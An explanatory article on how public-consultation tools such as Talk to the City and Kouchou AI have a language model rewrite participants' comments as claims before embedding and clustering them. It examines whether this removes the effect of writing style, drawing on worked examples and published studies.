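# Extracting claims with a language model before embedding participant comments

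## Why would a tool rewrite comments before comparing them?

In a public consultation, a government or another organisation asks people what they think about a policy, and participants often answer in their own words. Turan and McKenzie (2024), in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?*, describe the trade-off organisers used to face between large polls, which use narrow questions, and focus groups, which bring out detail from only a few people. Software that sorts free text by meaning is meant to offer both scale and detail. It usually produces a map on which each dot stands for an opinion and similar opinions sit close together.

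Some tools draw this map from the comments exactly as participants wrote them. Others first have a large language model rewrite each comment as one or more short, self-contained statements, called claims. Talk to the City, an open-source tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, and its Japanese successor, Kouchou AI, both do this. The language model together with its prompt (the written instructions it receives) is called the extractor. All later steps work on the claims. The reason for rewriting comments before comparing them has to do with how software measures similarity.

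### From text to map

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers called its embedding. OpenAI offers two such models, which by default produce lists of 1,536 and 3,072 numbers. Each list works like coordinates, so every text becomes a point in a space with that many dimensions. Developers train these models to place texts with similar meanings close together.

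The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings as seen from the origin:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the numbers at each position in the two lists and adding the results. The bottom divides this by the two embeddings' lengths, so only their directions affect the score. Two embeddings that point the same way score 1, two at right angles score 0, and two that point in opposite directions score −1.

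A clustering algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters, which a report usually presents as themes. With k-means, the analyst chooses the number of clusters in advance, and each text goes to the one whose centre is nearest. HDBSCAN groups texts that are densely packed together and leaves isolated ones ungrouped. Agglomerative clustering starts with each text on its own and keeps merging the closest clusters until no two are within a cutoff the analyst chooses. *When Models Disagree* (2026), a paper on the analysis of public comments, sets the cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.6, so that "Reduced food access" and "Reduces food access" count as one concern.

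People can't visualize 1,536 dimensions, so the tool also needs dimension reduction, which replaces each long list of numbers with a short one (two numbers for a flat map) while keeping as much of the relevant structure as it can. A common method is UMAP, which McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) introduced. It links each point to its nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points in the smaller space so that the pattern of links stays as similar as possible.

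UMAP prioritizes local distances over long ones. Neighbouring dots probably represent similar texts, but the distance between far-apart groups means much less, and McInnes and colleagues warn that the axes have no specific meaning. The layout also changes from run to run, and in small, noisy datasets UMAP can produce structure that is not there. Some tools run UMAP before they cluster, so these problems can affect the clusters as well as the picture.

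*Community-Informed AI Models for Police Accountability* (2024) uses the simpler design, which embeds Los Angeles residents' survey responses without rewriting them, reduces the embeddings with UMAP, clusters them with HDBSCAN and has a language model suggest a label for each cluster. Nishio (2024), in *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation by Yasukazu Nishio*, describes the longer design as Talk to the City implemented it at the time. A language model extracts concise, readable messages from each input, sometimes several from one. The tool then clusters those messages, lays them out with UMAP and has the language model write a commentary on each cluster. The AI Objectives Institute's *Talk to the City* page calls the result a "map of opinions". In both designs, how close two points are on the map depends on the angle between their embeddings, so anything that affects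 an embedding can affect the map.

### How style can put opponents together

Embeddings capture more than opinions. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) write that embeddings capture topical, stylistic and syntactic features, among other things. They open with the example of a political scientist who clusters senators' tweets together with summaries of congressional bills. Some of the clusters consist mostly of tweets or mostly of bill summaries, regardless of what the texts are about.

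The same could happen within a consultation, between people instead of sources. Style here means how someone writes an opinion (dialect, grammar, length, fluency, tone). A style confound occurs when comments that express the same opinion are placed differently in the analysis because of their style.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, one for opinion and one for style, and a council asked residents about bus fares.

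| | Comment | Opinion | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | "The council should not raise bus fares, as many residents depend on the service." | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | "dont put the bus up, loads of us need it" | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| C | "The council should raise bus fares, as the service cannot otherwise cover its costs." | −0.6 | 0.8 |

A and B agree, and only their style differs. A and C disagree in the same formal prose. All three embeddings have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product:

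cos(A, B) = 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

cos(A, C) = 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.36 + 0.64 = 0.28

B and C, which share nothing, score −1. An algorithm splitting these three comments into two groups will put A with C, which takes the opposite view, and leave B alone. A reader of the map would see a well-argued cluster about bus fares and, elsewhere, what looks like an unrelated comment.

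These invented numbers give style more weight than opinion. If opinion instead gets 0.8 and style 0.6, the signs of the similarities flip and A lands nearer to B. But the similarity between A and B is only 0.28, so a tool with a cut-off of 0.6 would list their shared opinion as two themes, each with only part of its real support. A style confound can split people who agree even when it doesn't group them with people who disagree.

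Fan and colleagues write an embedding in general form as a sum of four parts: the content of interest, observed confounders, unobserved confounders, and noise. Multiplying two such sums produces the term the analyst wants, which compares content with content, and several terms that involve confounders. Some of these pair the content of one text with the confounder of the other. They vanish in the toy example because opinion and style are on perpendicular axes. They may not vanish in real embeddings, which have no separate axis for style, and people who write alike may well also think alike, for instance because they live in the same neighbourhood. Fan and colleagues handle two confounders, source and language, for which they have labels. A consultation seldom has a label for how each participant writes, which is one reason to change the text instead of correcting the embeddings.

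### Other reasons to rewrite

Developers also rewrite comments to separate the topics in rambling ones, and for some this may be a stronger motive than style. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (Lequeu, Labat and colleagues, 2026) describes contributions to the Grand Débat National, a nationwide French consultation of 2019, that cover several topics and mix facts, criticisms, proposals and demands. A tool that embeds whole comments represents each one as a single point. A comment about bus fares and broken park lights then lands somewhere between the two subjects, or in the cluster of whichever takes up more of the text. Splitting the comment into two claims lets it count under both.

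Many comments also make no sense alone. "Yes, but not for pensioners" is a clear answer to a question about fares, but someone who sees it on a map of comments can't tell what it refers to. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines a rewritten sentence as valid if a reader can interpret it without any context and it is true under the same conditions as the original was in its context. The rewrite replaces pronouns with names and adds phrases that the surrounding text had supplied, such as "in the FIFA World Cup".

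The definition deliberately excludes what a sentence only implies, but consultation comments often rely on implication. "Lovely, another fare rise" opposes the rise only by implication, so an extractor has to interpret the comment as well as fill in references. Choi and colleagues worked with Wikipedia, partly because encyclopedic text is easier to rewrite than news or fiction. They expected social media posts to be difficult because so much of their meaning depends on a specific social setting. Even on Wikipedia, their annotators produced different valid rewrites of the same sentence and sometimes disagreed about whether a rewrite was possible. Consultation comments are probably closer to social media posts than to Wikipedia text.

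Rewriting also helps the person reading the results, because a list of one-sentence claims is much quicker to scan than a stack of paragraphs. According to the AI Objectives Institute's *Process Card* (2024), a Talk to the City report displays specific claims under each topic, together with the quotations that support them. Lequeu and colleagues argue that rewriting also helps with oversight, because once the texts are short, clear and on one topic each, older and more transparent methods such as embedding-based clustering can group them, and people can inspect each step. The language model still does the rewriting, so this only narrows the part of the process that is hard to inspect.

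Lequeu and colleagues also designed their final step to remove "linguistic markers of the writers" so that later steps treat all citizens alike. They cite research linking clarity of writing to socioeconomic status. If that link holds in consultations, a map that groups people by writing style also partly groups them by class.

### What it would take for style to be gone

A claim can look neutral and still depend on how the participant wrote. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define a stricter standard for models that make predictions from text. They call a model counterfactually invariant to an attribute if changing only that attribute would not change the model's output.

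Carried over to extraction, the condition looks like this. Let x(o, s) be the comment that expresses opinion o in style s, and let E(x) be the claims that the extractor writes from it. The extractor removes style if, for every opinion o and any two styles s and s′,

E(x(o, s)) = E(x(o, s′))

The condition is that, for a fixed opinion, the claims do not depend on writing style. A language model can give different answers to the same input, so the claims should have the same probabilities across styles, even if individual runs differ. *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (2026), which uses the same order of steps on material about US elections and the football World Cup, embeds and clusters its claims because the same claim often comes out in different words. Such variation does not violate the condition as long as it is unrelated to how the participant wrote.

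The condition is too easy to meet on its own. An extractor that returned "The participant has a view on bus fares" for every comment would satisfy it but be useless. The claims must therefore also preserve what the participant said.

It is also hard to check. Nobody sees the comment that the same participant would have written in another style, and comparing groups of real participants does not separate style from opinion, because people who write differently may also hold different opinions. The cleanest substitute is a matched pair, two comments that express the same opinion in different styles, as A and B do.

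Separating opinion from style also takes judgement. Veitch and colleagues leave it to the analyst to decide, case by case, which dependencies are spurious. In their example, an enthusiastic reviewer writes a longer, more detailed review, which other customers find more helpful. In a consultation, a fluent writer may likewise give three reasons where a hesitant one gives one. The extra reasons are real content, so it is reasonable for an extractor to keep them. An angry tone might be only style, or it might be a participant's way of saying that the issue matters a great deal.

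When the condition fails, the claims extracted from two comments with the same opinion differ in number, content, or wording.

Claim yield, the number of claims the extractor produces from one comment, can differ between comments and can be zero. Nishio reports a trial on a Japanese government consultation about AI and copyright that produced 5,957 claims from 2,013 people, just under three each. The claims could have been spread evenly, or long, polished comments could have supplied most of them. If A yields two claims and B yields none, B is missing from the map rather than misplaced on it, and inspecting the embeddings won't reveal the omission.

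The extractor can change a comment's meaning by misreading terse wording, dropping half of the comment, or adding something the participant didn't say, such as a reason. For example, it might misread "dont put the bus up" as a complaint about where a bus stop is going or, worse, as support for the rise. In the second case, the new claim is at (−0.6, 0), and its grammar is perfect, so a reader has no reason to suspect an error. Its cosine with a faithful, style-free version of A at (0.6, 0) is −1. The raw comments had a cosine of −0.28, so the rewriting has moved two people who agree further apart.

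An extracted claim can be accurate but keep traces of the participant's phrasing, and this leftover style still influences its embedding. The effect depends on how much style remains. If the opinion coordinates of A and B stay at 0.6 while their style coordinates shrink from 0.8 and −0.8 towards zero, A becomes closer to B than to C once the style coordinates drop below 0.6 in size. At 0.3, the similarity between A and B reaches 0.6, which is high enough for the cut-off in *When Models Disagree* to merge them into one theme. Between 0.6 and 0.3, A is closer to B than to C, but the two residents still show up as separate themes.

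## How do Talk to the City and Kouchou AI turn a comment into claims?

Kouchou AI is the easier of the two tools to follow because Hiroshima Prefecture tried it and documented how it works. *2025 年度 AI ラボ年次報告書*, the 2025 annual report of the prefecture's AI Lab by 江盛, 大島 and colleagues, divides the process into seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | What the operator can set |
|---|---|---|---|
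| 1. Extraction | Comments | Claims | The prompt, including how finely to split comments |
| 2. Embedding | Claims | One embedding per claim | No prompt; the embedding model runs automatically |
| 3. Grouping | Embeddings | A position on the map for each claim, and two levels of clusters | The number of clusters at each level |
| 4. First labels | Representative claims from each lower-level cluster | A label and description for each | The prompt, including how long and how abstract labels should be |
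| 5. Merged labels | The lower-level labels | A label and description for each upper-level cluster | The prompt, as in step 4 |
| 6. Summary | The upper-level clusters | An overview of the results | The prompt |
| 7. Display | All the results so far | One data file and a report | Nothing |

A language model writes the text in steps 1, 4, 5 and 6. An embedding model handles step 2, and step 3 uses older machine-learning methods.

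### Extraction

Suppose a resident answers the bus fare consultation like this:

> "dont put the bus up, loads of us need it. and its been pitch black in the park since november, they want sorting"

The operator uploads the comments as a CSV file (a simple spreadsheet format), and the language model receives them with the prompt. When a comment covers several topics, the model separates them. As 江盛 and colleagues explain, it also resolves references and supplies subjects that the participant left out, so that each claim makes sense alone. Japanese sentences often omit the subject, so an extractor working in Japanese often has to supply it.

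A good extractor would write two claims:

- "The council should not raise bus fares, because many residents need the bus."
- "The council should repair the park lights, which have been out since November."

The resident never mentioned the council, fares or lights. Nothing in the comment identifies "they", and the extractor has to infer the lights from the darkness. Most people would make the same guess, but the extractor wouldn't need to guess if a resident wrote "The council should repair the lights in the park". How much the extractor adds therefore depends partly on how the participant writes.

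Kouchou AI comes with a standard prompt that 江盛 and colleagues describe as general-purpose. It contains basic instructions for extracting and tidying opinions and doesn't refer to any specific consultation. Operators can replace it, and the Hiroshima staff did so twice. For posts on X about the 2025 election for governor, they told the model that it was an expert data analyst and asked for concise summaries in plain Japanese. They allowed it to split a post into two opinions if necessary, but said that one was usually better. They also told it to leave out advertising, news and product promotions.

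Their second prompt, for a survey about the future of digital technology in Hiroshima, was much longer and explained what the prefecture had asked and why. The staff wanted claims to keep personal experiences and to make clear whose they were, such as a parent's or a student's. Each claim also had to show at a glance which area of life it concerned, such as schools, medical care or transport. The staff again wanted the model to split a response only when really necessary.

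Both prompts therefore favour one claim per comment. An extractor that followed them closely might combine the resident's two points into a single claim about fares and lights, which would defeat the purpose of splitting. In one run on the survey, Kouchou AI produced 3,179 claims from 2,953 responses, just over one each, even though some responses ran to 3,000 characters.

The standard prompt also tells the model to extract opinions, whether or not participants wrote any. *AI anna→Public hearing AI* (2025), a note by a Kouchou AI user, describes an analysis of questions that people had put to AI Anno, a chatbot run by the Japanese political party Team Mirai. The model turned the questions into opinions. The user concluded that the prompt has to change with the material, and suggested extracting only the criticisms from posts on X, or only the questions from a set like this one. The same problem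 could arise in a fare consultation. "Why are fares going up again?" might be a request for information or a complaint, and a model told to extract opinions will probably make it a complaint.

### Embedding and grouping

The pipeline then handles the two claims separately. In the Hiroshima trial, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large model turned each claim into an embedding. By then the extractor has fixed the resident's missing apostrophes, but a phrase like "loads of us" could still affect the embedding if the extractor kept it.

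Kouchou AI then uses UMAP to reduce each embedding to two numbers, and groups the claims by those numbers using hierarchical clustering, which builds larger clusters out of smaller ones. UMAP's distortions can therefore affect the clusters.

The operator chooses the number of clusters before the run, and the tool produces that many whether or not people's opinions divide that way. It has no similarity cut-off like the 0.6 in *When Models Disagree*, so the harm that leftover style can do depends on the number chosen. With a few large clusters, two differently worded claims against the fare rise will probably end up together, but with several hundred small ones, a slight difference in wording may be enough to separate them.

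Choosing the number of clusters is awkward because the number of claims is unknown until extraction finishes. *Regular Wide-ranging AI Development*, a set of notes on the tool's development, suggests waiting until then and taking the cube root of the number of claims. For 10,000 claims, that gives about 22 top-level clusters. If each of these splits into 22 again, there are 484 lower-level clusters with about 21 claims in each, so a reader sees only about 20 items at a time. The notes also argue that two levels are too few for large datasets because a person can take in only so many labels.

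The Hiroshima results show how clusters can go wrong. One upper-level cluster, about older people and digital technology, contained two lower-level clusters with the identical label "digital support for older people" and others with very similar labels. Another combined disaster information with tourism. 江盛 and colleagues found its meaning hard to see at a glance, though they add that odd combinations can also point to something unexpected. The duplicates look like the split support that a style confound would produce, but they could just as easily come from asking for too many clusters or from giving two different groups of claims the same label. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

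### Labels, summary and display

Suppose the resident's first claim is clustered with other claims against the fare rise. The language model receives several representative claims from that cluster and writes a label based on what they have in common, such as "Keep bus fares down", with a short description. In an example from 江盛 and colleagues, claims about more nurseries, shorter waiting lists for them and better after-school care become "a better environment for raising children". If the resident's claim is not among the representative ones, it adds to the size of the cluster but doesn't affect the label.

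The next step works mainly from labels. "Keep bus fares down" and "More evening buses" might become "Affordable and frequent public transport", while the claim about lights might go under "Safety in public spaces". The Hiroshima staff also included a sample of claims from each merged cluster in their prompt for this step. They asked for simple names that refer to areas of daily life and told the model to avoid vague words such as "comprehensive", which changed the labels considerably. The model then writes an overview from the upper-level clusters, summarising descriptions of groups of claims that are several steps away from what the resident wrote.

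*県民の多様な声の可視化をAIで支援する『ブロードリスニング』の検証結果について* describes a trial by Iwate Prefecture (岩手県) in northern Japan. Readers see an overall summary, then a map with a colour for each cluster, then a summary of each cluster. Officials can open any dot on the map to read the opinion behind it. The prefecture used comments from workshops about happiness and from a consultation of children from primary school to high school. One of the maps covers 177 comments by primary school pupils about their lessons.

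Those children's comments would have been a good opportunity to look for a style confound, since a seven-year-old and a seventeen-year-old with the same opinion will write it very differently. Iwate mainly assessed how quickly the tool sorted the comments and how easy the overview was to understand. In the broader Hiroshima trial, staff checked whether Kouchou AI could find the main points in long texts, separate different topics and discard posts that contained no opinion. They also asked how much time it saved, and one employee said it sorted 3,000 responses in under half an hour, a job that used to take several days. Neither trial compared participants who write differently.

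### From short statements to raw posts

The AI Objectives Institute dates the design of Talk to the City to February 2023. One of its first large uses was Recursive Public, a pilot on how the public could help govern AI. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) reports that the institute ran the pilot with the British think tank Chatham House and vTaiwan, a Taiwanese civic technology community, with OpenAI funding. The pilot recruited 1,067 people in three groups, who took part through Polis, a website where participants write statements and vote on one another's.

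Talk to the City extracted the key arguments from these statements, mapped them by meaning, and grouped similar ones into topics. Participants had also voted, so the analysts could measure agreement within each topic. They found strong consensus on digital rights, for example, and much more division on geopolitics and security.

Polis statements are short, and each has to make sense to the strangers who vote on it. They are already close to claims, so the extractor had relatively little to rewrite. The map's success in that pilot is therefore weak evidence that extraction works well on rambling or fragmentary comments.

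Talk to the City also spread in Taiwan. In 2023, Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, ran a consultation on generative AI with the Collective Intelligence Project. The AI Objectives Institute produced a report from that consultation in English and Mandarin. In a meeting transcript from Tang's ministry, moda, the vTaiwan member Jia-Wei Cui says that the ministry, vTaiwan and an AI academy all wanted to use the tool.

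People in Japan soon used it on much rougher material. Nishio's *Broad Listening, TTTC, Digital Democracy, and Plurality* lists three early examples from 2024. In May, Nishio analyzed the copyright consultation. In June, the AI engineer Takahiro Anno published one map of reactions to his candidacy for governor of Tokyo and another of issues before the city's assembly. Anno, who was 33 and had no established party behind him, won more than 150,000 votes, according to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026).

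That October, Nippon TV's programme *news zero* used Talk to the City on posts about Japan's general election, in a project that Anno led. The project covered more than 38,000 posts, according to *A Review of the House of Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening* (Nishio, 2024). In January 2025, the Tokyo Metropolitan Government used Talk to the City and other methods to analyse 27,915 opinions for its long-term strategy, according to *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening* (Nishio, 2025).

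Claims are harder to extract from posts on X than from Polis statements, and Choi and colleagues expected this kind of text to be difficult to rewrite. Japanese users still adopted the same basic design.

Anno announced the Digital Democracy 2030 project in the same month. Until then, an analyst had to run the software as a set of Python scripts, as Nishio (2025) recalls in *Digital Democracy 2030 Study Group*. To give local governments a tool they could operate themselves, the project released Kouchou AI in March 2025. Nishio (2025) describes it in *public information AI* as partly based on Talk to the City. Its new features included file uploads for people who don't program, clusters within clusters, and a view that highlights where opinions are densest on the map.

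This density view may depend heavily on how the extractor words the claims. If it writes every objection to the fare rise in nearly the same words, those claims will lie very close together and stand out. An equally common opinion would look sparser if the extractor varied the wording more. By April 2025, the developers were discussing how to curb excessive summarisation, though they may have meant the labels and overviews as much as the claims.

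### Versions that sort claims without embeddings

The early version of Talk to the City, in a folder of the project's code called "scatter", embedded its claims and clustered them with BERTopic, a software library for finding topics in collections of text. Kouchou AI inherited this order of extraction, embedding and clustering. Other versions of Talk to the City have a language model sort the claims instead.

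One of these, Talk to the City Turbo, has the operator build a pipeline by connecting blocks on a screen. In the basic pipeline from tttc-turbo's *AI Pipeline Engineering Guide #1*, the first block, "Cluster Extraction", uses a language model to draw up topics and subtopics from the comments, with short descriptions. A second block, "Argument Extraction", receives both the comments and this list of topics. A third merges the results into a report, and none of the blocks computes an embedding.

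For the resident's comment, the model might first read the whole consultation and propose "Transport", with a subtopic on fares, and "Parks", with a subtopic on lighting. It would then extract claims from the comment and assign them to those subtopics. If few people mention the lights, the first pass might not create a subtopic for them, and the second pass would have to put the claim under an unsuitable subtopic or leave it out. In Kouchou AI, by contrast, every claim the extractor writes gets a place on the map, however rare it is, even if the cluster around it has a misleading label.

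tttc-turbo's documentation calls the results "atomic claims" and expects the person who uploads the data to have no technical skills, though they can edit the prompt. It also describes a button with which members of the public could mark a claim as inaccurate, in the wrong category, or not part of the dataset. At the time of writing only the last option worked, and it removed the claim from the report.

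In May 2024, the AI Objectives Institute published a process card for another version of Talk to the City. The card lists GPT-4 and Claude as the language models and no embedding model. The language models extract, cluster, merge and summarise people's views, using separate prompts. The settings the institute found most useful include the number of clusters at each level, suggested top-level themes, quotation length, and how aggressively to merge duplicates. Sorting with language models also produced errors, with up to 10% of the opinions in the institute's reports either repeating another opinion in the same topic or appearing under the wrong topic.

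The question of whether extraction removes the style confound therefore applies in full to the early Talk to the City, to Kouchou AI, and to any other tool that embeds its claims. Turbo and the May 2024 version don't embed claims, so leftover style cannot shift an embedding. The other two risks remain, since a language model still determines the number of claims a comment yields and their content. Turbo may add another risk. It takes its topics directly from the comments, before any rewriting, so people who name their subject clearly could influence the list of topics more than people who write "they want sorting". Nobody appears to have tested this. Versions of Talk to the City differ in design, and a later release could bring embeddings back, so a reader who wants to know how style might have affected a report has to find out which version the organisers used.

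## Does rewriting comments take the style out of their embeddings?

Kouchou AI and the early Talk to the City embed claims rather than raw comments. How much they gain from this depends on how much style the embeddings of raw comments carry and how much of it remains in the embeddings of claims. Nobody appears to have measured either with these two tools. The closest evidence comes from experiments on literary texts, a benchmark of embedding models, studies of authorship and one experiment on a French consultation.

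### Style in general-purpose embeddings

The nearest thing to a large set of matched pairs may be Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style* (1947), which retells a brief quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) took 73 of these retellings and 73 very short news items by Félix Fénéon, which cover many subjects in one ironic style. They had GPT-4o rewrite the bus stories in Fénéon's style and the news items in Queneau's many styles. This gave them four classes of 73 texts in French and four in English.

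| | Many styles | One style |
|---|---|---|
| One subject | Queneau's bus stories | GPT-4o's rewrites of the bus stories |
| Many subjects | GPT-4o's rewrites of the news items | Fénéon's news items |

They embedded the texts with 12 models, sorted them into four clusters with k-means and checked how well the clusters matched the classes. The published score is the average of purity and normalised mutual information. Purity is the share of texts that belong to the largest class in their cluster, and with four equal classes it can't fall below 0.25. Normalised mutual information is 0 when the clusters are unrelated to the classes and 1 when they match perfectly. A random grouping would score roughly 0.15, and a model whose embeddings reflected only whether a text was about the bus would score about 0.5.

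With the embeddings reduced to two dimensions, mistral-embed scored 0.85 on the French texts, so it must have separated Queneau's originals from GPT-4o's rewrites of the same stories. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a smaller version of the model used in the Hiroshima trial, scored 0.53 in French and 0.64 in English. all-MiniLM-L12-v2 had the lowest French score, 0.39. Embedding models evidently differ a great deal in how much information their embeddings capture besides the subject.

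Icard and colleagues also measured how far the texts in each class spread around their centre, averaging over 30 runs of UMAP because its layouts vary. For all 12 models in both languages, the news items spread further apart after GPT-4o rewrote them in many styles. Subject still had a larger effect than style. Fénéon's originals, with many subjects and one style, spread more than Queneau's, with one subject and many styles, for 9 of the 12 models in French and 11 in English. The researchers also looked for the features behind the effect of style and found modest correlations with measures of readability and vocabulary (0.36 in French, 0.18 in English) and with the frequency of function words, small grammatical words such as "the" and "of" (−0.28 and −0.25).

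A larger comparison also suggests that embeddings reflect style less than meaning. *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark for style embeddings, compared 40 models, including the semantic models normally used to sort texts by meaning. The main results cover only English. When clustering texts by author, register and other stylistic labels, the semantic models scored between 2.7 and 11.5, where 100 is a perfect match, and the best model built for style scored 25.9. On three datasets of English dialects, the semantic models scored between 22 and 27 out of 100, and the best style model scored 57.

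Another STEB task tests whether a model matches texts by style or by content, using an idea from *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen, 2022). In its simplest form, the model must match a text with one of two others, one that shares its style and one that shares its content. Only the style match counts as correct. Most of the semantic models scored about 5% across 11 datasets, so they nearly always matched on content. Qwen3-Embedding-8B matched on content less often and scored 24%.

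The embeddings still contain style, however. Rivera Soto and colleagues divided basic linguistic features into five bands each and trained simple classifiers to predict the bands from each model's embeddings. The classifiers were right 43 to 52% of the time with the semantic models, compared with 20% for guessing.

These results are fairly good news for tools that embed raw comments, and they suggest that rewriting could remove only a limited amount of style. But almost all the comments in a consultation on bus fares are about the same subject, and they differ mainly in whether people support the rise and why. That difference is much finer than the one between a text about a bus quarrel and a text about a murder. Neither study compared the effect of style with the effect of taking the opposite side. Style could therefore have little effect across a whole consultation and still split the comments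 on one topic into separate groups.

When Fan and colleagues removed the signal of one confounder, language, from embeddings in a multilingual search, the share of searches that ranked the right document first rose from 18% to 83%. Removing style would probably help less, because differences in style are much smaller than differences in language.

### What survives a rewrite

The part of the Queneau experiment closest to extraction compares the 73 original bus stories with GPT-4o's rewrites in a single style. If rewriting takes the style out, the rewrites' embeddings should be closer together than the originals'. They were for 8 of the 12 embedding models in French but only 5 in English, where the rewrites were further apart on average across models. With text-embedding-3-small, the French rewrites were closer together than the originals and the English ones were further apart.

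The prompts may explain some of this. The English prompt limited each rewrite to fewer than 30 words, while the French one set no limit. A rewrite that short has to leave out details, and rewrites that keep different details would end up further apart. An extractor also drops details when it condenses a long comment. Icard and colleagues suggest a different reason for the weaker effects in English, that the translators had already flattened some of Queneau's style. The measure is also imperfect, because UMAP preserves long distances poorly and a widely spread class has many of them.

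*Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026), from the same laboratory, uses Stéphane Tufféry's 96 retellings of another bus journey and 96 passages each from Proust, Céline and Yourcenar. Three language models each rewrote every bus story in the style of each novelist, producing 864 imitations. A classifier trained on the novelists' own texts assigned 66% of the imitations to the intended author, compared with the one in three expected by chance.

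The researchers also grouped the embeddings from 13 models into three clusters, to see whether the clusters would match Tufféry's texts, the novelists' texts and the imitations. Mean purity was 0.66, which is hard to interpret because the imitations make up 864 of the 1,248 texts, so purity by the usual formula can't fall below 0.69. The researchers must have calculated it differently, and the chance level of one in three applies only to the classifier. The three groups of texts also differ in subject, not just style.

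The imitations give the more informative result. They all tell Tufféry's story, but differences in how far their embeddings spread still correlated with differences in stylistic features, at about 0.1 to 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 means that one quantity accounts for only 4% of the variation in the other. The strongest correlations were mostly with the number of named people, places and organisations, which is arguably content. The language models were also instructed to write in a marked style, whereas an extractor is normally meant to write plainly. The experiment shows that embeddings can register style in text that a language model wrote, but it provides little evidence about how much of a participant's own style remains after extraction.

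Research on authorship is more informative on that point. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested whether software could still identify who wrote a text after a language model rewrote it for clarity and professionalism. On blog posts by 50 people, a neural network trained to recognise authors was right 81.5% of the time before rewriting and 15% after, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. On emails by 20 people, its accuracy fell from 71% to 19%, compared with 5% for guessing. A simpler classifier that counts patterns of characters and words was still right 42.5% of the time on the rewritten blog posts.

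Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered the simpler classifier's accuracy on the blog posts by 5 percentage points, compared with 38.5 for full rewriting. An extractor that only tidies comments would therefore leave most of the style in place. After full rewriting, some of the remaining accuracy probably comes from content. The neural network's accuracy hardly fell on news articles, where each journalist covers a regular subject and can be identified by it.

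Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, studied a group trait, the author's first language, rather than individual authorship. They trained classifiers to sort abstracts of academic papers into eight language categories, counting American and British English separately. On F1, a measure of accuracy on which guessing would score about 0.13, the classifiers scored between 0.60 and 0.73 on the originals and between 0.34 and 0.57 after a language model had rewritten them. Academic abstracts contain few outright errors, so the surviving signal was probably subtler than bad grammar. Consultation comments are much rougher to begin with, so rewriting may remove more of their signal.

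Rewriting can also introduce a style of its own. In one of Utami and Sasano's tests, on abstracts from 2015 and earlier, the classifier recognised 56% of the British texts before GPT-4o rewrote them and 11% afterwards. It recognised 70% of the American texts before rewriting and 77% afterwards, but it also labelled many rewritten texts by other authors as American. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) also reports that rewriting weakens the cues to an author's personal traits and shifts classifiers' predictions towards older, male and politically liberal authors. If an extractor imposes a style in this way, comments from people who already write in that style will change least.

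How much of the original survives also depends on the model and the prompt. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), personal stories were easier to match to their originals when GPT-5.4 rewrote them than when Claude or, especially, Gemini did. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an automatic optimiser to find a prompt for summarising students' forum posts. The optimiser rewarded summaries that were close to the post in meaning and far from it in style.

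None of these authorship studies extracted claims from a consultation, and most used software designed to detect style. Ordinary embeddings respond less to style. When Malik and Awan shuffled the words in their texts, the neural network's accuracy fell from 71% to 20.5%. The accuracy of MiniLM, a small general-purpose embedding model, fell only from 38.5% to 36%, because it relied mainly on which words the texts contained. Traces of style that let specialised software identify an author may therefore barely move a point on an opinion map.

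### The Grand Débat experiment

Lequeu and colleagues clustered real consultation comments before and after rewriting, in what is probably the closest published test of this design. The comments come from the Grand Débat National, whose online questionnaires ended by asking whether participants had anything to add. The questionnaires covered four themes, which were taxation and public spending, the ecological transition, the organisation of the state, and democracy and citizenship.

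Lequeu and colleagues started with 355,000 comments and removed duplicates and any comment shorter than 30 or longer than 600 characters, which left 240,000. They selected 1,231 of these, spread evenly across themes and lengths. Five annotators with a background in political science marked 2,285 spans in them. A span is the part of a comment that deals with one topic, in the participant's own words, and it can combine passages from different places in the comment. One of four language models then rewrote each span as a claim, and the annotators corrected the claim where necessary. The researchers used this dataset, called GDN-CC, to train smaller models, which they ran on all 240,000 comments.

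With both spans and claims, two effects of extraction can be separated. Splitting comments into spans divides up the topics but keeps the participant's wording, which changes only when the spans are rewritten as claims.

For the clustering experiment, they embedded comments, spans and claims with a multilingual version of MiniLM, reduced the embeddings with UMAP and clustered them with HDBSCAN. They compared the clusters of spans and claims using two standard scores that can be computed without a known correct clustering.

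The silhouette score measures whether a text is closer to its own cluster than to the next one. If a is its average distance to the other texts in its cluster, and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other cluster, then

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A claim against the fare rise that lies 0.4 from its own cluster and 1.0 from the nearest other cluster scores (1.0 − 0.4) / 1.0 = 0.6. The maximum is 1, and a negative score means the text is closer to another cluster than to its own. The score for a clustering is the average of its texts' scores.

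The Davies-Bouldin score compares the width of clusters with the distance between them. If Sᵢ is the average distance of the texts in cluster i from its centre, and Mᵢⱼ the distance between the centres of clusters i and j, then

Rᵢⱼ = (Sᵢ + Sⱼ) / Mᵢⱼ

Each cluster's highest R is the one it has with the neighbour it overlaps with most. The Davies-Bouldin score is the average of these highest values, and a lower score is better.

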